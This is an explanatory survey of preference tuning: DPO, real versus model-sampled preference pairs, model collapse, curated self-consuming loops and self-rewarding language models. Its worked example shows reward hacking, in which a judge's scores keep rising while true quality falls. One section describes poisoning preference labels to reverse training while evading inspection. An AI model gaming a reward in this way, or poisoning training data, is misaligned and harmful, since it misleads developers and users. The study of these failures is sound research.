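# Real data and model-sampled comparisons as preference signals for training AI models

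## What is a preference pair, and who supplies its two answers?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language, image and video models. The model can already produce fluent text or plausible pictures, and developers use comparisons between outputs to steer it towards the ones people prefer. Each comparison is a preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better (the chosen output) and one as worse (the rejected output). Usually a model generated both. Some researchers consider this a weakness because a model's samples contain its faults, and they propose using human-written text, photographs or recorded video as the chosen output. Others find that a model often learns more from its own samples than from outputs from people or other models.

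### From a verdict to a training signal

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", one answer might be that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and the other that the sky reflects the sea. The labeller marks the first as better. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser).

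Learning from thousands of such verdicts requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a comparison gives no information about whether either answer is good.

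The older way of using these verdicts goes through a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give any output a score. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers and no comparison takes place. They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and ask people to pick the better one. On those choices they fit the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, by minimising the average of

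$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. In the last step the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

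The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without it, training could push the policy toward answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or make it produce only a few answers that score well.

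All of this depends on a sound reward model, and a poor one, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, can greatly affect what the policy learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

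$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. The ideal policy thus reweights the reference model by multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that the reference model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high.

Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term in $Z(x)$. Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

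$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs in the dataset. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer about scattered light and halves that of the answer about the sea. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied chance that the right answer is preferred rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.405. The pair also has less influence on further training, because DPO weights each pair by the implied chance of the wrong order, which is now one third.

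The loss also falls when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew while the chosen answers became less probable.

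### Imitation and comparison

A real example can be used in SFT or in a preference pair. SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the example and contains no term for any particular wrong answer. In a preference pair, the same example is paired with a specific failure, and the update pushes the model away from that failure. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) rest much of their case on this difference in *RealDPO*, a paper on video generation. They argue that SFT gives the model the supplied clip as the only correct reference and no indication of where its own errors lie.

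Evidence from language models suggests that the same kind of text can make a model worse when used for fine-tuning but improve it when used as the preferred answer in a pair. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning text from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made the Olmo reasoning model worse. The developers then paired such text, as the preferred answer, with answers from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). The 7-billion-parameter version's average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7 in a single evaluation run. Because the preferred text came from a model, the result supports the value of contrasting stronger and weaker answers but does not show whether human data helps.

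### Who produced the answers, and who judged them

People call preference data "synthetic" when a model wrote the answers and also when a model supplied the labels, but either can be true without the other. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, a model writes the answers and people judge them. In a recipe that *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes as increasingly popular, models do both. The language model generates several answers to each prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Both methods produce model-sampled pairs, because a model generated both answers. Labels or scores that come from a model are synthetic feedback, regardless of who or what wrote the answers.

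A real-positive pair has a human-written text, a photograph or a recorded video on the chosen side and a generated or degraded output on the rejected side. Cheng and colleagues pair recorded clips with videos that their model generates from the same captions. They decide in advance that the recording is the chosen one, so nobody compares the two clips in each pair. In the same paper, they also use a model to judge a real output, which is rarer. They had VisionReward, a reward model for video, score a recorded clip and a generated one of the same scene, and concluded that such models are poor judges of human movement.

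| | People decide the label | A model decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| **A model produced both answers** | Labellers compare two samples from the SFT model, as in Rafailov and colleagues | A reward model picks the best and worst of several samples, as in Xiao and colleagues |
| **One answer is real** | Researchers rank every recorded clip above a generated one, as in Cheng and colleagues | A video reward model scores a recorded clip and a generated one, a test of the scorer by Cheng and colleagues |

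In practice, preference pairs don't always fit the table neatly. In a human-verified pair, a person has checked or corrected the outputs or the label, even if a model made the first version. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), about a system that researches and writes long illustrated reports, takes its chosen side from 8,000 human-curated records of work on such tasks. Its rejected side comes from the model's own attempts, which are presumed to be worse. The loss fell from 0.693 at the start of training to 0.024 at the end. The model had evidently learned to tell the two sides apart easily, but the low loss doesn't show whether it relied on differences in quality or on some surface habit.

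A known answer can also replace the judge. For a model that checks actions on a graphical interface using images taken before and after each action, *Q-Reflector* (2026) sampled five responses per case and sorted them by whether the final verdict matched an audited label. This produced 559 pairs from 880 cases. The method does not check the reasoning behind a verdict, which can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

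Samples are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as another model, an earlier version or a person. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is normally on-policy because the model keeps generating new answers as it trains. DPO usually runs on a fixed dataset, so even pairs sampled from the SFT model are strictly on-policy only at the first step, before the weights change. Chen and colleagues came closer to on-policy training by regenerating both answers to the UltraFeedback prompts with the models they planned to train. Human text and recorded video are inherently off-policy. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers, to bring it closer to that SFT model.

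### Where recent models get their pairs

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of Japanese-English language models, follows the popular recipe closely. The developers drew four answers per prompt from each SFT model and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the best with the worst and kept a helpfulness pair only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least two points. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to favor longer answers. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Each SFT model also served as the reference model.

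Olmo 3, by contrast, took its pairs off-policy. For the reasoning model, the developers labelled answers by model size instead of using a judge. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. For the chat model, they added pairs that a GPT model judged. When they updated the older pipeline with stronger answer-writing models and a stronger judge, the benchmark average did not improve (55.4, against 55.5 with the old data). They suspected that the answer-writing models had all become too good for the pairs to contain much contrast. The average rose to 57.4 when they made sure that weak models wrote some of the answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

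Pairing a large model's answer with a small model's may not work well for every model being trained. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), five datasets, each built from one large and one small model, raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model by only 0.55 points. A preference mix made for an Olmo 2 model raised it by 3.18 points. The Qwen3 pair that had been used for Olmo 3 raised it by 0.17.

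Some of these pipelines use human-written answers, but at least one team replaced some of them with the model's own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a small chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The recipe is probably older than the report, since the model's competitors date from 2023 and 2024. The developers used a reward model to score samples for writing tasks, and people constructed and labelled the pairs for following instructions. For safety, they first tried human-written refusals as the chosen answers. The SFT model gave these texts very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. The developers switched to refusals that the model itself produced under a special instruction, and report that these side effects did not occur.

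### The claim against model-sampled pairs

Cheng and colleagues state the opposite view most directly, writing that preference learning on synthetic data alone "fails to address the distribution errors inherent in the pre-trained generative model". A distribution error is a systematic difference between what a generator produces and what it should produce. They give the example of three clips generated from the same prompt, each starting from different random noise. All three have badly rendered limbs, so an annotator has no good clip to choose.

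"Synthetic" in that sentence refers to the clips, so better labels, even human ones, would not answer the objection. The paper criticizes reward models for a separate problem, reward hacking, in which training can raise the score a reward model gives while people see the videos get worse.

The strength of the claim depends on coverage, the extent to which a dataset includes the kinds of output, good and bad, that matter. If every sample shares a fault to the same degree, the fault cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference and no label can penalise it. If some samples lack the fault, selection can favour them. If a model renders a movement correctly in 30 of 100 independent attempts, four samples, the number used for LLM-jp-4, will include a correct one 76% of the time. At one success in 100, the figure is 4%. Drawing 200 samples would raise it to 87%, but this helps only if the judge can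 recognise the correct clip.

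## What happens when a model is trained again and again on its own selected output?

Training on the best of a model's samples changes what the model generates next. Repeating this process creates a self-consuming loop, in which each version of the model learns from the outputs of earlier versions. In each round, the current model generates a batch of outputs, people or a reward model choose which ones to keep (a step called curation), and the next version trains on those, with or without some real data. Researchers first studied the loop without curation.

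### Model collapse without selection

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as the gradual loss of the original data's distribution when models are trained on data generated by earlier models. Rare outputs disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the outputs vary little and barely resemble the original data. The paper attributes this to three errors that build up over the generations: each training set is a finite sample, a model can't represent every distribution, and training doesn't find the best fit.

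Sampling error alone is enough to narrow a model's output. Suppose one output in a thousand has some rare property, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples from the one before. There is a 37% chance that none of the samples has the property, in which case a model that copies its data exactly will never produce it again. If some samples do have it, its share drifts up or down by chance. Eventually only one output remains, and each output's chance of being that one equals its original share.

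Collapse can take a long time. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For a bell curve refitted to $n$ of its own samples each round, the spread reaches zero after about $n$ rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had it continue each passage and trained the next generation of the model on the continuations. Later generations were worse at predicting the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation after the original produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

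At about the same time, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, repeatedly trained image models on generated images. In a face generator trained only on images from earlier generations of the model, a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. An error in a model's distribution can therefore grow even if nobody selects for it. A model of handwritten digits produced illegible ones by the tenth generation. When the researchers changed the sampling to favour typical, clean-looking outputs, as many image generators do, the digits stayed legible, but variety disappeared faster, until the model produced essentially one version of each digit.

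The conditions in these experiments are harsher than in ordinary practice. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) points out that many studies replace all the old data in each round, whereas training sets collected from the internet presumably accumulate old and new material. Accumulation slows the loss of variety but doesn't necessarily stop it. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), the differences between generated texts still shrank by 22% when the dataset kept expanding.

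According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), outside information can prevent the degradation, either as fresh real data or as a verifier that helps choose the synthetic data. A human choice between two samples also adds outside information, so results from training loops without selection don't carry over directly to preference tuning.

### Adding a choice

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and users can pick one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects only the enlarged pictures, which developers can use to train other models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this into a mathematical model. Let $p_t(y)$ be the probability that the model in round $t$ produces output $y$. The model draws $K$ samples, and a user picks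 one with probability

$$P(\text{pick } y_k) = \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + \dots + e^{r(y_K)}}$$

where $r$ is the hidden score from the Bradley-Terry model. With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula itself. The next model then learns to imitate the picks. Unlike DPO, it makes no use of the rejected samples.

If the new model reproduces the picks exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_j)}}\right]$$

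The factor $H_t(y)$ is $K$ times the chance that $y$ wins against $K-1$ random samples from the same model. It can't exceed $K$, so with four candidates no output can more than quadruple its share in one round. As $K$ grows, the random samples average out and the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

If two outputs are equally common and have scores of 1 and 0, one round of training with pairs of candidates raises the better one's probability from 50% to 62%. One round with very many candidates raises it to 73% instead. An output with probability zero stays at zero however many candidates are used.

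Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with no real data added, the expected reward rises every round by an amount that depends on its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest score that the original model's outputs can reach. The theorem concerns $e^r$, but the average of $r$ also rises because users favour higher-scoring candidates. The gain comes from differences between the candidates, since choosing among equally good ones doesn't change the average. The average can't rise past its maximum, so the gains must shrink to zero, and therefore the variance must too.

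If the original model has some chance of producing top-scoring outputs, the loop ends with a model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. Two styles that users like exactly equally would both remain. But selection cannot make the model produce anything better than the best output it could already produce, which is a mathematical statement of the coverage problem.

The researchers illustrated the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When a classifier scored the images by how much they looked like airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the score was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about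 some classes than others.

If a fixed fraction of every training set is real data from a reference distribution, the expected reward still rises above that of the reference data, but the model can stay close to that data. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far it can move away when curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates each curated output is chosen from. For example, with four candidates and curated outputs making up one fifth of the training data, no output can exceed four times its share in the reference data, however many rounds follow. In their CIFAR-10 test, which used confidence as the score, real images kept the classes roughly equal while the average score rose and then levelled off.

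Samples saved from the original model can replace real data as the reference distribution in this proof. They limit the drift in the same way, but they also keep that model's errors.

### How repeated DPO compounds

DPO leads to the same arithmetic. Its ideal solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose developers make the newly trained model the reference for the next round, and the scores don't change. The second round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $t$ rounds

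$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ thus have the same ideal result as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Each round penalises moving away from the reference model, but the reference also changes between rounds, so the total penalty weakens. Ferbach and colleagues found that in their loop, with large $K$, $t$ rounds of curation likewise match one round of reward maximisation with $\beta = 1/t$. If developers keep the original reference model instead, repeating the round with the same scores gives the same ideal solution each time.

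Suppose there are four possible outputs, which the original model produces with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0. A judge scores them 1, 0, 1.5 and 5, and $\beta = 1$. The judge's scores are correct except for the third output, whose true score is 0.5.

| Round | First output | Second output | Third output | Fourth output | Average judged score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
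| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 71.8% | 25.9% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 0% | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 0% | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 25.2% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.37 | 0.63 |

The third output is worse than the first, but the judge's error raises its share from 1% to 75%. Without selection, its expected share would have stayed at 1%. The fourth output is by far the best, but it never appears because its share starts at zero and selection only multiplies existing shares.

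Over the first four rounds, the true average nearly doubles as the second output disappears. After that, the true average falls while the judged average keeps rising. This is reward hacking, and a developer who watched only the judge's scores would miss it.

### Loss of variety

The loop reduces variety even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose two good styles have true scores of 1 and 0.9 and start out equally common. With $\beta = 1$, the first is 2.7 times as common as the second after ten rounds, and 148 times as common after fifty. This small difference in score nearly eliminates the second style, although most users might have wanted to see both.

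This result depends on a single fixed score. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed a loop in which two groups with different tastes take turns at choosing. Each pick comes from the first group with probability $q$ and from the second with probability $1-q$. In the limit of many candidates, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

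As one group's favourite becomes rarer, its denominator shrinks, so each of that group's picks raises the favourite's share by a larger factor, which keeps it from disappearing. If the groups' tastes are far enough apart, the model settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites have a share close to $q$.

Suppose one output scores 3 with the first group and 0 with the second, and another output has the opposite scores. If the first group makes 70% of the picks, the outputs' shares settle at about 72% and 28%. But if developers average the two groups' scores before training, the outputs score 2.1 and 0.9, and the first output displaces the second almost entirely within ten rounds. So a pipeline that fits one reward model to everyone's labels can lose an output that a large minority prefers, even if every label is sincere.

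The proof assumes a perfect fit and separate groups of favoured outputs. Its error bound for a finite number of candidates, $K$, shrinks slowly as $K$ grows, so the bound is a weak guide to what happens when users choose among four candidates.

### Errors and sabotage in the judging

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what happens when some of the choices are hostile. They imagine a company that pays people to pick the wrong outputs on a competitor's platform. A fraction $\phi$ of the picks follows the hostile score $\tilde r$ and the rest follows the genuine score $r$. From their update for large $K$, the change in expected reward in one round works out as

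$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is the progress due to honest users. The second depends on the covariance between the hostile and genuine scores. If the hostile score tends to be high where the genuine score is high, the covariance is positive and the model still improves. If the two scores tend to move in opposite directions, the second term is negative, and the model improves only if the first term is larger in magnitude. The equation does not depend on motive, so it applies equally to a well-meaning judge with a systematic error.

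In Wei and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users preferred the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. When trained on the users' true preferences, the model produced more and more airplanes. Wei and Zhang then altered the preference labels on 20% of the pairs. They chose the pairs that would do the most damage while keeping the corrupted scores close to the genuine ones, to make the attack hard to detect. The model came to produce mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes the users liked least.

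When the researchers flipped labels at random on the same share of pairs, the model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles, though the results varied considerably between runs. This suggests that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Image quality did not noticeably decline even when the attack was targeted, so inspecting individual pictures would not have revealed the attack. Adding real photographs moved the mix of classes back towards that of the real data, but not towards what users preferred.

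The attack is somewhat idealised because the attacker knows what proportion of the altered labels will reach the competitor's training data. The simulated preferences are also simpler than human ones. The experiment does show that a minority of wrong labels can reverse the direction of training if their errors are consistent.

### When the judge changes too

So far the score has stayed the same from round to round. If developers train a new judge each time, the exponent becomes a sum of the different judges' scores:

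$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(y)\right)$$

Errors that differ randomly between judges partly cancel in this sum, while real differences in quality add up. In the four-output example, suppose developers replace the judge after round four with one that gives the third output its true score of 0.5. That output's share then falls below 1% by round ten, whereas it would reach 75% with the original judge. New human labels on the model's latest outputs could also correct the score, because by round four the overrated output makes up an eighth of the samples and labellers would see it often.

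But a judge that changes during training can also make matters worse. If it learns from the model's outputs, or if the model judges itself, its errors may grow in the same direction as the model's. Proofs that assume a fixed score don't cover that case, and only experiments with such judges can show how often it happens.

### How real training differs from the proofs

Ferbach and colleagues' proofs for curated data assume that each new model fits the selected distribution perfectly. Wei and Zhang list a similar assumption, that every update finds the best possible solution, as a limitation of their analysis. This kind of assumption leaves out the sampling errors that cause collapse when there is no selection, but a real training loop has both selection and sampling errors.

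Assuming perfect fitting also makes rare outputs look easier to find than they are. If the fourth output in the example starts with a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the formula gives it a probability of 94% after four rounds. But a developer who draws 100,000 samples in the first round has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and the judge can't reward an output that the model hasn't produced. Repetition can help with rare outputs, because each round in which the judge rewards them makes them more common in the next round's samples.

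Training a neural network on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers, because the network doesn't store a separate probability for each output. A model can therefore start to produce outputs that were in none of its training data, which may be improvements or new faults. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations of models produced text the original model would essentially never have produced, and they regard it as accumulated error. When DPO makes both answers in a pair less probable, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

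In practice, selection is often stricter than the Bradley-Terry rule. The LLM-jp-4 pipeline, for example, uses best-and-worst pairs. It has only one round ($t=1$ in the formula), so errors can't compound across rounds, but a small $\beta$ can have much the same effect in a single round.

Models also learn from one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when this happens, more human curation of one model can leave it less aligned with its users' preferences in the long run.

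## What have repeated rounds of synthetic feedback done to language and image models?

The proofs about selection mostly assume a fixed judge. In several experiments with language models, the judge changes because the same model writes the answers and scores them. These experiments usually run for two to four rounds. Image models more often train against a fixed scorer, but for hundreds or thousands of small steps. When such a loop goes wrong, the cause may be the answers or the labels, and researchers have to change one while keeping the other the same to find out which.

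### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. A fine-tuned copy of the same model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the next version was trained on these pairs with DPO. The first of the paper's three iterations was only supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned from its own labels twice.

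GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, although it saw no new marking examples.

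However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. Scores also fell from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their training prompts had little to do with such tests. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps.

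The contrast between answers seems to have mattered. When Yuan and colleagues added only the high-scoring answers as examples to imitate, the model did not improve.

### A judge that runs out of scale

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that gains may stop because nobody trains the judge. In its method, the model that writes and judges answers also compares pairs of its own judgments to decide which is more accurate. DPO then trains the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgments. To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers treated answers with nearly the same score as equal, choosing the shortest from the top group and rejecting the longest from the bottom group.

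Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through four rounds of training, with 5,000 prompts in each. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop, with the same control on length, reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final score was 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary loop, a difference within the margin of error.

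The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because it had become biased. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, it increasingly chose whichever judgment came first. The average score for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Since the original model wrote the answers throughout, the rise was due to the judge and not to better writing.

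If all scores rose by the same amount, the preference pairs would not change. But near the top of a five-point scale, the judge gives good and very good answers almost the same score, so it can no longer separate them.

It is less clear that training made the judge more accurate. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a fixed set of 170 pairs, compared with 53.0% for the judge in the ordinary loop. When each judge was tested on pairs it had selected, the figures were 64.5% and 64.4%.

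When a large outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, chose the answer pairs for the first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. The paper suggests that Starling may have favoured long answers.

### The same answers with better labels

The clearest evidence of harm from labels comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 7 billion parameters, then ran two rounds of preference training. In each round, the model wrote five answers per prompt. Models of this size are poor at scoring answers out of five, so the researchers used a reward based on the model's probabilities:

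$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the original one. An answer scores highly if training has already made it more probable, so if an early update raises the probability of a wrong answer, the next round of labels can favour that answer again.

For comparison, they ran the same loop with an outside reward model, InternLM2, and used the correct answers to the training questions to improve its labels. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

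| Model and source of labels | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, its own labels | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, its own labels with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, outside labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, its own labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, its own labels with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, outside labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

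In the first round, all three Llama-2 runs used answers from the same fine-tuned model, so the difference of almost 11 points between using Llama-2's own labels and using outside labels must come from the labels. After that, the runs sampled from different models, so the 19-point difference after round two reflects both answers and labels. The outside judge also had an unusual advantage, because many training prompts came from the same five tests and it had the correct answers. Still, Llama-2's own answers were evidently good enough to learn from when the labels were reliable.

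Llama-3's labels were unstable too. Wang and colleagues compared how successive versions of the model ranked the same five answers, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the ordinary loop, the measure averaged −0.22 after the first round. The two versions agreed on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings.

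CREAM uses this disagreement to weaken the labels. It converts the average agreement between versions into a number $C$ between 0 and 1 and trains on each pair in both orders:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

With $C = 0.73$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the labelled winner a 73% chance of being better, instead of pushing that chance towards 100%. At $C = 0.5$, the labels have no effect. Using $C$ this way protects the model from labels that change at random between versions, but not from an error that both versions share.

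### How a judge's preferences enter the data

A judge has self-preference bias if it rates its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. In a self-rewarding loop, this bias can still favour the model's most typical answers, even though the model writes all the candidates itself.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which the reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of its probability under the current model, and that model also serves as the reference. Putting this reward into DPO's ideal solution gives

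$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If that answer is correct, the model becomes more accurate without learning anything new; otherwise it becomes consistently wrong. The effect compounds faster than it would under a fixed score, because the exponent doubles each round instead of growing by a constant amount.

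A judge's preferences can favour the generator even when the judge is a separate model. Preference leakage is a bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. The two may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's outputs, or they may belong to the same family. A high score can then reflect their relationship as well as quality.

Nominally self-rewarding loops often include another model's judgment. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, scored answers to create judging examples for the self-rewarding baseline. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o both to screen the examples from which its model learned to judge and to evaluate the results. Using GPT-4o in both roles probably doesn't explain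 the differences between the self-rewarding loops compared in the paper, since those loops began with the same examples, but it could exaggerate how much all of them improved on the starting model.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *West-of-N*. They planned to use GPT-4 for evaluation, so they used PaLM 2, a Google model, to generate the AI labels for one of their comparison methods.

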